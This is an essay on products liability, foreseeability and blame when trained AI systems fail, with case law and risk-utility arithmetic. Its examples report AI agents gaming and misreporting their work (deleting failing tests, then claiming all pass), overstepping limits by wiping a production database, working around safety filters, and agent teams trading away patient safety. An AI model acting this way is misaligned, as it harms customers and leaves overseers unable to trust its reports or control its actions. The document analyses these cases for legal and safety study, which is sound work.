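# Design Defects and Emergent Misbehaviour: Who Is to Blame When AI Systems Fail

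## How AI systems are made, how they fail and what the law calls a defect

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes cause harm that nobody programmed or wanted. The developer, the organisation that trained the system, may argue that the behaviour emerged from training and that no one could have foreseen it, while the injured party may argue that the developer designed the system badly. Courts already have rules for complaints about defective products, known as products liability, which they developed over the twentieth century for cars, bottles and medicines. It is still an open question in law how well those rules fit a product whose behaviour its maker did not write, and in moral philosophy whether anyone deserves blame when such a product fails.

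In a hypothetical case, a software firm uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision, to repair a customer's ordering system. The firm tells the agent to make all the tests pass. Each test is a short program that checks whether the code gives the right answer. Two tests keep failing because the code has a fault. The agent deletes both tests and reports that everything passes. The firm installs the new version with the fault still in it, and the customer cannot take orders for two days.

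Neither the developer nor the software firm, which is the deployer because it put the model to use, told the model to delete tests. Yet similar failures do happen. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) quote a user whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" and did not fix the bug. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes an agent that removed a security protection despite instructions to keep it, then reported that all tests passed.

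### What people choose and what training produces

Programmers write a conventional program line by line, so an engineer can look for the lines that cause harmful behaviour, but a coding agent's model has no such lines. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, its developer starts with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it.

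Developers then train the model further. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a positive score for wanted outputs and a negative score for unwanted ones. For code, an automatic check such as a set of tests can supply the score. The finished model is a very large collection of numbers that nobody chose individually. If the model tends to delete inconvenient tests, that tendency is encoded somewhere in those numbers.

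People decide most of what shapes the numbers. In the hypothetical case, the developer's staff chose the objective. If the training score depended only on whether the tests passed, deleting a test earned the same score as fixing the fault. They assembled the data, which may have included many examples of programmers switching off troublesome tests. They built the training environment, the practice setting in which the agent attempted its tasks, and either locked the test files or left them open to editing. Before release, they decided what to check, including whether to look at how the agent passed as well as how often. They chose the safeguards, such as whether a person must approve a deletion, and judged the agent ready to sell. The deployer chose the wording of the instruction, gave the agent access to the test files and installed the result without reading the changes.

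Developers describe some of these decisions themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the sources of the training data (public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated) and the methods for filtering them. It also describes later training towards a written statement of values, and evaluations in seven areas before deployment. The two models have identical weights. Fable is on general release with extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users can get Mythos with looser safeguards, so people chose every difference between the two products. The card also reports behaviour that nobody decided on. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks to get the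 user's task done.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much such choices can change a behaviour that no one programmed. They altered the tests in standard coding exercises to contradict the written instructions, and told the agents to follow the instructions. Any solution that did so would fail the tests, so they counted every pass as cheating. On one set of realistic, multi-file software problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. When the researchers gave it the option to stop and flag the problem for a human, the rate fell to 9%. On a set of simpler exercises, a strict prompt telling the model to stop and explain any flawed test cut its cheating from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but worsened performance on ordinary tasks.

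The experiment tested 2025 models on tasks designed to be impossible, so its percentages do not measure how often models cheat in everyday work. The remedies also worked unevenly, and the option to stop reduced cheating much less in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. But the experiment shows that a decision about a prompt or a file permission can raise or lower the frequency of conduct that emerged from training. A deployer can often change the prompt and the permissions without the developer's help, which makes it harder to say whose decision it was.

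In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, causing a 30-hour outage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". PocketOS's founder put more weight on how the systems around the agent were set up, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The hosting company's interface let a single command wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on that same volume, and credentials with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another. Both accounts may be accurate, but the founder's is more useful to a lawyer because a person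 could have set up each of these things differently.

### Reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and distribution shift

**Reward hacking** means earning a high training or test score in a way the designers did not intend. The agent's deletion of the tests fits that description if its training rewarded passing tests regardless of how it did so.

**Goal misgeneralisation** occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions, although its training reward was correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, therefore distinguish it from cases where the designers' specification was flawed. Suppose the developer rewarded only code that truly worked, but in every exercise the test report was clean exactly when the code worked. The agent could have learned to pursue the clean report, and its training scores would not have revealed this.

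**Distribution shift** is a difference between the conditions in which an AI system is trained and those in which it is used. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) calls it very widely documented. It is more a circumstance in which failures happen than a type of failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent outside its training conditions may stop doing anything useful, or may stay capable but pursue the wrong goal. For example, a coding agent that had practised only on disposable copies, where deletions did no harm, would face a distribution shift when it first worked on a customer's real system.

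Each of these explanations accounts for the same missing files, so the record of what the agent did that day may not be enough to choose between them. The choice matters for blame because each explanation involves a different decision. If the scoring rule was bad, the complaint is against whoever wrote it. If the exercises were too narrow, the complaint is that the developer did not vary them, or did not compare them with the jobs its customers would bring.

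### What counts as a defect

American courts take much of their vocabulary here from the Restatement of Torts, a treatise by the American Law Institute that has no binding force of its own but that many states have followed. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a textbook chapter, reprints the 1998 version, which divides defects into three categories:

- A product has a **manufacturing defect** when it departs from its intended design.
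- It has a **design defect** when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving that alternative out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- It has a **warning defect** when reasonable instructions or warnings would have done the same, and leaving them out makes it not reasonably safe.

*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) uses the textbook example of a manufacturing defect, a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The other bottles on the shelf are fine, whereas a design defect would be in every one.

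One AI product can face all three complaints. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes hypothetical software that looks for abnormalities in MRI scans. If the software is unreliable on low-resolution images and the maker does not mention this, a misdiagnosed patient can allege a failure to warn. If it keeps learning in use and gets better at spotting some abnormalities but much worse at spotting others, the patient can allege a design defect. If the maker promised that the software would learn from human radiologists but left that feature out by mistake, there may be a manufacturing defect, because the product differs from the one the maker meant to sell.

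The deleted tests look most like a design problem, because every customer gets the same model and the agent that did the damage was the product its developer intended to ship rather than a faulty copy of it. Not all scholars accept this way of sorting AI failures. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, finds that the distinction between design and manufacture does not fit AI neatly and would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Geistfeld, in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, would stop comparing the product with a blueprint and define a defect as a malfunction in performance that frustrates consumers' expectations.

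The classification affects which standard of liability applies. Negligence is the default in American law, as a Lawfare essay on AI agents explains, and it requires the claimant to prove that the defendant failed to act as a reasonable person would. Under strict liability, the defendant's conduct does not matter. Section 402A of the 1965 Restatement makes the seller of a defective, unreasonably dangerous product liable even if the seller "has exercised all possible care", but the claimant must still show that the product was defective.

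Sharkey lists the practical reasons courts gave for such a severe rule: manufacturers were better placed to test, they could spread losses through insurance or prices, and victims could rarely prove what had gone wrong inside a factory. Those reasons apply best to cases like the exploding bottle. For claims about design and warnings, courts moved back towards asking whether the manufacturer had acted reasonably, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says "strict" liability in those areas has drifted towards negligence.

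In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas case that CALI reprints, a driver said that the rear axle assembly of his nearly new pickup truck came apart and made him crash. Ford said that the crash broke the axle. A jury awarded the driver $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from the maker's specifications or planned output. Without that requirement, the court reasoned, jurors might condemn the truck's design without asking whether a safer one existed. The customer with the broken ordering system would face the same choice between two kinds of claim. It would have to either identify how the agent departed from what the developer meant to build or propose a better design. Products liability also typically covers physical injury and damage to property, and two days of lost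 orders may be neither. A claim under the customer's contract with the software firm could be easier.

### The argument that no one is to blame

A developer facing a claim over the deleted tests could join these ideas into a defence:

1. The behaviour emerged from training.
2. Nobody can foresee what emerges from training.
3. What nobody can foresee is not a defect.
4. Where there is neither defect nor fault, no one is to blame.

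Parts of this argument have respectable support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave, and the 1998 definition of a design defect covers only "foreseeable risks". The same four-step argument can be made in much larger cases, including the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

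Whether premise 1 is true depends on what "emerged" means. If it means that nobody wrote the behaviour, the premise is plainly true of the deleted tests, but if it means that nobody could have predicted the behaviour, the premise already assumes premise 2. A defendant may also use the word to suggest that the AI acted on its own and so caused the harm in the defendant's place, which is known as the autonomy defence. The Brookings paper rejects this defence, arguing that companies which market a product's ability to learn must also answer for what it learns, and that investigators can trace a machine's decisions back to choices that companies made.

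The difficulty with premise 2 is deciding how precisely a developer must foresee a harm. No one could have named the two test files or the customer, but by 2025 users and researchers had publicly reported coding agents deleting and rewriting tests, and a competent developer might be expected to anticipate harm of that kind. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) makes a bolder claim about fabrications, which have led courts to sanction lawyers who relied on AI. It argues that fabrication can be a calculable result of a model's architecture and input, and therefore a "foreseeable engineering risk". The argument covers one mechanism and one type of error, so it cannot show that every unexpected failure was foreseeable. Premise 2 has to be checked separately for each failure, against what had been documented about reward hacking, sycophancy (a model's learned tendency to flatter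 or agree with users) or distribution shift.

Premise 3 is wrong as a general statement of doctrine. The word "foreseeable" appears in the Restatement's definitions of design and warning defects but not in its definition of a manufacturing defect, which applies even if the manufacturer took all possible care. The developer therefore needs the court to treat the agent's behaviour as a matter of design, and would lose some of its protection if courts adopted Herbosch's proposal about training data. Even if the court does so, the developer's protection depends largely on how courts test the design of a trained model and whether they allow the development-risk defence, which excuses dangers that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed.

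The last premise conflates legal liability, which determines who pays, with moral blame, which concerns who deserves reproach. Strict liability deliberately separates the two: a bottler that took every care still pays for the exploding bottle, though it is not to blame. *Law Proofing the Future* favours private insurance as the more efficient answer to unexpected losses from AI, and an insured victim can receive money without a finding against anyone. There can also be blame without liability. Suppose the developer's engineers had watched the agent delete tests during trials, and their managers had released it anyway to meet a deadline. The managers would have behaved badly even if a valid contract term barred the customer's claim and the developer owed nothing.

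## What "emergent" and "foreseeable" mean

The first two premises of the developer's defence connect a scientific term, "emergent", with a legal one, "foreseeable". Writers on AI liability use "emergent" in several senses, but they often treat emergent behaviour as if it could not be foreseeable.

### Four meanings of "emergent"

A person who calls an AI system's behaviour emergent may mean any of these things:

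- **Nobody programmed it.** No engineer wrote an instruction to behave that way.
- **The developer did not predict it.** It surprised the people who built the system.
- **Nobody could have predicted it.** No feasible testing or study before the event would have revealed it.
- **It comes only from interaction.** Parts or agents that behave acceptably on their own produce it when they work together.

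The coding agent's ability to write correct code also came from training, so the lack of an instruction to delete the tests does not help a court judge how surprising the deletion was. The developer's surprise is little better as evidence, since a developer that runs no trials will be surprised by almost everything. Behaviour that arises from interaction can still be predicted, as when road engineers predict the traffic jams that form when many cars interact. Only the claim that nobody could have predicted the behaviour would support the premise that what emerges from training is unforeseeable.

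Even that claim needs narrowing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a developer may be unable to predict which customer's job will end with a deleted test. But the developer can still run ten thousand trial jobs and count the deletions, just as a casino that can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel knows roughly what the wheel will earn in a year. A behaviour would be entirely unforeseeable only if no such count could have caught it.

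### The case that emergence defeats foresight

Curtis Karnow, a California judge, has written about the problem since the 1990s. His *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996) examined why distributed AI systems are difficult for tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which relies on causation. *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (Karnow, 2013) turned to foreseeability and argued that negligence and strict liability are probably insufficient to hold companies liable for autonomous robots. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) summarises the reasoning. Because a complicated robot interacts in non-linear ways with complicated surroundings, nobody can foresee its actions or the harm they may do, at least in the sense the law requires. Karnow was writing about future machines, and did not count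 the drones of 2013 as autonomous.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, uses "emergence" for behaviour that is both useful and unpredictable, and avoids "autonomy" because it suggests that the machine makes decisions as a person does. Engineers want this kind of behaviour. A company that sells a machine for its ability to find solutions nobody has thought of is unlikely to have predicted them all. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, a reply to Calo, Balkin (2015) also describes the behaviour of robots and AI systems as emergent and warns that their actions "may not be predictable in advance".

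Calo gave Legal Newsline the example of a hybrid car whose designers have made efficiency a priority. To run efficiently, the car teaches itself to start each day with a full battery. One night the owners forget to plug it in, so it runs its petrol engine in the closed garage to charge the battery, and the fumes kill the family. "Something goes wrong, but there's no perpetrator," Calo said, because nobody intended the behaviour.

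The example shows behaviour that nobody programmed, but it is less persuasive as a case of behaviour that nobody could have predicted. The designers chose efficiency as the goal and let the software start the engine, and the danger of running an engine in a closed garage is common knowledge. The car's reason for starting the engine was new, but an engineer who asked when the car must never start itself would probably have thought of garages within minutes.

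Erdélyi and Erdélyi accept that some systems may cause "genuinely unforeseeable categories of harm". They propose a guarantee fund, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, to compensate victims of such harm whose lawsuits were unlikely to succeed. They define emergent behaviour as behaviour that depends on the interaction of a system's elements. Behaviour can be emergent in this sense and still be foreseeable, so each claimed example of unforeseeable harm needs its own evidence.

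Computer scientists have also disagreed about what "emergent" means. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), a law article on AI agents, cites that paper for the claim that capabilities "appear suddenly and unpredictably".

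Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as right only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the score goes from 0.1% to 35% to 90%. The score appears to jump, although the underlying skill improved gradually and anyone who had measured *p* would have foreseen the rise.

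Some jumps in ability are real, though, and some of those are partly predictable. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their overall error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even under smoother scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) showed that training smaller models further on a task can help predict when larger models will be able to do it.

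The dispute matters less to a court than the shared vocabulary suggests. It was about whether researchers can predict a large model's abilities before training, but a developer about to release a model has already trained it and can test it directly.

### Behaviour that arises between agents

Interaction is a harder problem, because a developer may test every part and still miss what the parts do together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared how a single AI agent and a team of nine agents, all running on the same model, handled the same jobs. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or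 less, but no program could do both. Catching 95% of cases would have cost about $1,445 per patient even with no unnecessary treatments, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another job, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at three points. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one job reliably predicted how a team would behave on the next.

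The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the assembled program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it. Adjusting for those three behaviours shrank the single agent's average advantage from 24.1 points to 3.9. The explanation worked much less well for the news recommender. The labels may also be biased, because another AI model assigned them from the transcripts after the researchers had told it how each run ended, though it had to quote evidence for each label.

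Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that tests of a single agent do not let an operator forecast what a team will do. But running the team about thirty times in each arrangement, as they did, forecasts it quite well. A company that sells a team of nine agents after testing only one has not tested its product. The researchers also found that appointing one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and having the manager write a safety specification first worked as a remedy in most cases.

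The study covered only Claude models, and its tasks were designed to put safety and cost in conflict. All the agents worked for the same side. Karnow's worry applies more strongly when agents from different companies interact on an open network, because no single company can assemble and test the whole system beforehand.

### Where foreseeability enters a lawsuit

Abungu explains that American courts consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case: duty, breach and proximate cause (also called scope of liability). Abungu imagines an agent that controls a home's appliances and switches on the electric stove while the resident sleeps, starting a fire that injures the resident. A court would ask a different question about this accident at each stage.

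**Duty** is the question of whether the developer owed any care to people like the resident, and a judge decides it. The classic dispute is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railroad guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, which injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large and that foreseeability belongs to the later question of how far liability should reach. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but most states still do, and most of those look closely at the particular claimant's injury or risk.

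**Breach** means the developer failed to take enough care. A jury usually decides this by considering how likely an injury was, how severe it might be and what precautions were available. Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. For the stove, *B* might be the burden of requiring the resident to confirm before the agent turns on anything hot. Breach does not depend on which accident actually happens. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

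**Proximate cause** requires that the injury be among the risks that made the conduct careless. Connecticut courts ask whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A burn from an unattended stove clearly meets this test.

Abungu wants judges to treat injuries caused by the misalignment, malfunction or misuse of autonomous agents as a foreseeable category of harm. Juries would still examine the details later. The proposal would stop a developer from ending a case early by arguing that the injury happened in a strange way, but it covers only personal injury and would not help the customer who lost two days of orders. Foreseeability would also matter in a contract claim. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that under the United Nations convention on international sales, a party in breach pays only for loss it foresaw or ought to have foreseen when it made the contract.

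### The kind of harm and the way it happens

Courts generally require a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it happens. Two cases from the early 1960s, both still standard in textbooks, show how the rule works.

In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australian cases, held that the operator was not liable for the fire. The operator could reasonably have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but fire was a different kind of damage, which it could not have foreseen.

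In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because the lamps were a known source of danger and burns were a foreseeable kind of injury, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion that caused them.

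The third Restatement of Torts reaches a similar result with a different test. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In its best-known illustration, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. American courts have also found harm foreseeable when it came about in remarkable ways. Abungu cites two such cases. In one, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track, and it hit the same passenger in a second crash. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone that later fell and killed a bystander.

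Calo's car looks like *Hughes*, because poisoning by exhaust fumes in a closed garage is a familiar kind of harm and only the way it happened was new. The case of the deleted tests looks similar if the harm can fairly be described as "faulty software reaches the customer". The rule does not require the developer to have understood how training led the agent to prefer deletion.

Herbosch applies this reasoning to AI generally. Negligence requires a foreseeable category of harm, and most current systems have obvious ones, such as a wrong analysis or a collision. Herbosch thinks writers who see a crisis here are treating current systems as if they were as unpredictable as a hypothetical general intelligence.

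### How general may the description be?

The rule only works if someone first decides how to describe the harm, and each side has an interest in the answer. The claimant will say that an agent cheated on a task, which by 2026 any developer could expect. The developer will say that this agent attacked this company on this day, which nobody could. Both descriptions may be true of the same event. The deleted tests allow at least four:

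| Description of the event | Precaution it points to |
|---|---|
| An AI system will do some harm | Not releasing any AI system |
| A coding agent will cheat on a task | Checking how the agent succeeds as well as how often |
| An agent that can edit its own tests will delete those it fails | Locking the test files, or requiring approval for deletions |
| This agent will delete these two files on this day | Protecting these two files on this day |

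English courts have struggled with the same choice. Soon after *Hughes*, the Court of Appeal heard *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, in which a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals. The vat erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. The court accepted that someone might have foreseen burns from a splash, but it treated an eruption as a different kind of accident, and the worker lost. The exploding lamp in *Hughes* is hard to distinguish from the erupting vat. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotting boat on its land, and two boys jacked it up to repair it. The boat fell and paralysed one of them. The Court of Appeal thought the foreseeable accident was a child falling through rotten planks, but the House of Lords thought it was children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, so the boy won.

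A developer can fairly object that any harm is foreseeable if it is described generally enough. Somebody could always have predicted that a new technology would do some harm to someone. If that were enough, foreseeability would no longer limit liability, and negligence would in effect become strict liability.

One reply is that foreseeing a risk does not settle whether the developer had to act on it. Under Hand's formula, the size of the risk also matters. The fire in Sydney Harbour came before the Privy Council twice. In the second case (1966), the owners of two damaged ships brought different evidence, which showed that the engineer on the operator's ship should have recognised a small risk of fire. This time the operator lost, because the possible damage was great and stopping the spill would have cost nothing.

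The other reply is to ask whether the description would have helped the developer choose a precaution. If the harm is described only as "some harm", the only sure precaution is to abandon the product, which Hand's formula would rarely justify. The most detailed description is too narrow to justify even precautions worth taking. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent deletes tests in one job in 10,000, causing an average loss of $2,000 each time, and that customers run a million jobs a year. The expected loss to any one customer on one job is 20 cents, which would justify almost no precaution. Across all customers it is $200,000 a year. If locking the test files costs $50,000 a year and prevents nine-tenths of the losses, the developer should lock them. A developer that describes the harm as an injury to one named customer is comparing the whole cost of the lock with a tiny part of its benefit.

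This favours descriptions like the third one in the table, which is specific enough to suggest a safeguard and general enough to count everyone the safeguard would protect. It also distinguishes cases that look alike. A developer who knows only that agents cheat on tests has not been warned that one will break into another company's computers. A claimant would need more specific evidence, for example that agents with network access look for answers outside their test environment.

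Both replies still require judgment. A safeguard can look obvious once everyone knows what went wrong, so courts try to judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time. Some precautions, such as restricting an agent's permissions, also guard against many harms that nobody has listed. A developer who leaves them out may be careless, but the parties can still dispute whether the particular injury fell within the risk.

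### Whose foresight counts

So far the defendant has been someone who could test the system, but the deployer is often in a weaker position. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, raised this problem in a 2020 article on negligence and AI's human users. A doctor who uses AI to read scans knows that it will sometimes be wrong, but if its workings are opaque, the doctor may be unable to tell which readings are wrong. It is then unclear what more a careful doctor should have done with any particular scan.

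Herbosch, who draws on Selbst's article, answers that if the doctor cannot judge individual readings, a court can instead ask whether the hospital acted reasonably in adopting the tool, continuing to use it and supervising it as it did. That is a sensible answer for a hospital that had a choice of tools and could see their error rates, but it helps less where only the developer holds the evidence.

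Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* treats that imbalance as the main problem. People predict one another fairly well because they have similar bodies, upbringings and cultures. They apply the same expectations to AI systems, which often sound human but fail in ways people do not. Developers could discover these failures through testing, but they have little incentive to do so because the results could later be used as evidence that they knew. Rane would therefore judge each party by how responsibly it acted on what it knew, or should have known, about the system, so that developers could not gain a defence by avoiding tests.

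Building on work by Selbst and two co-authors, Abungu adds that opacity results from developers' decisions, because they often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability. Abungu argues that developers should therefore not be able to rely on unpredictability they engineered. This is a good reason to make them bear the risk, but it does not show that they foresaw any particular kind of harm. They may also have had no comparably capable design that was interpretable, since Abungu acknowledges that researchers still struggle to explain what happens inside large neural networks.

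*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* tries to show that at least one kind of failure follows rules. Its model of how an AI drafts a legal brief represents each kind of text, such as correct analysis or fabrication, as a short list of numbers. At every step the model takes a weighted average of the text so far and produces the kind that best matches that average. If *x* and *y* are the first two numbers in the average, correct analysis scores 0.8*x* and fabrication scores 0.9*x* + 0.5*y*. The opening material makes *y* negative, which lowers fabrication's score. Each further step of correct analysis raises *x* and brings *y* closer to zero. After six such steps fabrication scores higher, and the AI invents a case when the lawyer has come to trust it.

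The authors call this an intentional simplification, and they chose the numbers themselves, so nobody can use it to calculate when a commercial system will invent a case. The law does not require that calculation. By the time of their paper, courts in several countries had dealt with filings that cited non-existent cases, including one American brief with nearly thirty defective citations. Those incidents make fabrication a foreseeable kind of error whether or not the physics is right. They also count against the lawyers who file such briefs. The authors think the more immediate consequences fall on these lawyers, since a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it.

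The developer's premise is most plausible for harms that nobody had seen or had reason to look for. Herbosch concedes that more general systems could behave in ways that make even the category of harm unpredictable. In 2025 Herbosch described AI as limited to specific tasks, but that description fits less well now that, as Abungu notes, agents operate websites and desktop applications on their own. A wider range of tasks mostly means more harms that a developer should consider, but it also makes the developer more likely to miss some.

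## When a trained model is defectively designed

To win a products liability case, the injured party must prove that the harm was foreseeable, that a product caused it, and that the product was defective. The last two are harder to prove for a trained AI model than for a truck or a bottle.

### Whether a model is a product

Software companies often argue that they provide a service. This matters because, as Sharkey explains, courts have exempted sellers of professional services, such as doctors and architects, from strict liability.

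A federal judge in the Middle District of Florida considered that argument for an AI chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, spent months talking to chatbots on Character A.I., an app whose "Characters" imitate celebrities and fictional people, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, and the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

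The legal definitions were of little help. Section 402A of the 1965 Restatement, which Florida follows, does not define "product", and its examples are objects such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, for instance when claimants blamed video games and films for inspiring a killing. But in an earlier Florida case, a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The court accepted the app as a product because the claim was about a defect in the app, not any idea it conveyed.

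The judge in Orlando followed the same approach in May 2025, treating Character A.I. as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had objected both to what the chatbots wrote about sex and suicide and to the app's design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and made its Characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

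The decision only let the case continue, and no one had yet proved a defect. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, raises the possibility that early wins like this one will give claimants false hope. The distinction between the app and its ideas is easier to apply to a missing age check than to training. If a claimant says that training taught a model to encourage a dangerous plan, the harm comes through words, and the developer will call the claim an attack on expression. The claimant will answer that the training score was a design choice like any other. This is less of a problem with a coding agent, because deleting a file does not express an idea.

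Sharkey would stop asking whether a product is tangible. A product liability claim could instead go ahead if it arose from something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm. Sharkey also points out that courts hold makers of defective components liable, so a developer might be liable even if another company built the finished application around its model.

### The tests for a defective design

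Under the **consumer-expectations test**, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. European law uses a version of this test. Under the **risk-utility test**, a design is defective if its avoidable risks outweigh the burden of avoiding them, including any loss of usefulness.

Section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement sets a more demanding risk-utility test, under which the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design was available when the product was sold or distributed.

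Scholars disagree about how many courts require plaintiffs to show a reasonable alternative design. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski, who helped draft the requirement, defend it as the majority position. Sharkey writes that courts have not widely adopted it, although most use some form of risk-utility test. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, since the easiest way to show that a risk was avoidable is to describe a design that would have avoided it.

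Henderson and Twerski also argue that consumer expectations cannot work on their own as a test of design. Examples from AI give their argument some support. An ordinary customer can reasonably expect a coding agent not to delete the tests it was told to pass. But few patients would know how many tumours a scan-reading model should miss, especially if it misses fewer than a doctor but raises more false alarms. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge the product's minimum safety.

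The same court had earlier changed the burden of proof in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on a sloping building site when his colleagues thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He did, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. Barker's experts testified that the loader needed stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that seat belts would have made it harder to escape in an emergency. The jury found for the manufacturer, but the court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly.

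Tobriner held that a claimant could win under either test. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant only has to prove that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, because it has most of the evidence about alternative designs and their cost. Jurors may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. They judge with hindsight, so a manufacturer that took reasonable precautions can still lose.

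The use of hindsight weakens the developer's third premise, that something nobody can foresee is not a defect. Section 2(b) gives that premise more support.

### A risk-utility calculation

Suppose that customers run 100 million sessions a year with a coding agent, and that the agent does serious damage in 1 session in 100,000. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. The agent causes 1,000 failures a year. A safeguard would cut the rate to 1 in 1,000,000, which leaves 100. If the average failure causes $20,000 of harm, the harm avoided is:

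100,000,000 × (1/100,000 − 1/1,000,000) × $20,000 = $18 million

If the safeguard costs $5 million a year, the design without it fails the risk-utility test.

The cost must include any inconvenience to customers. Suppose the safeguard also interrupts 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions, or 100,000 a year. If each interruption costs the customer $50 in lost time, the total cost rises to $10 million, and the safeguard is still worthwhile. If each costs $130, the total rises to $18 million, and the safeguard no longer has a net benefit.

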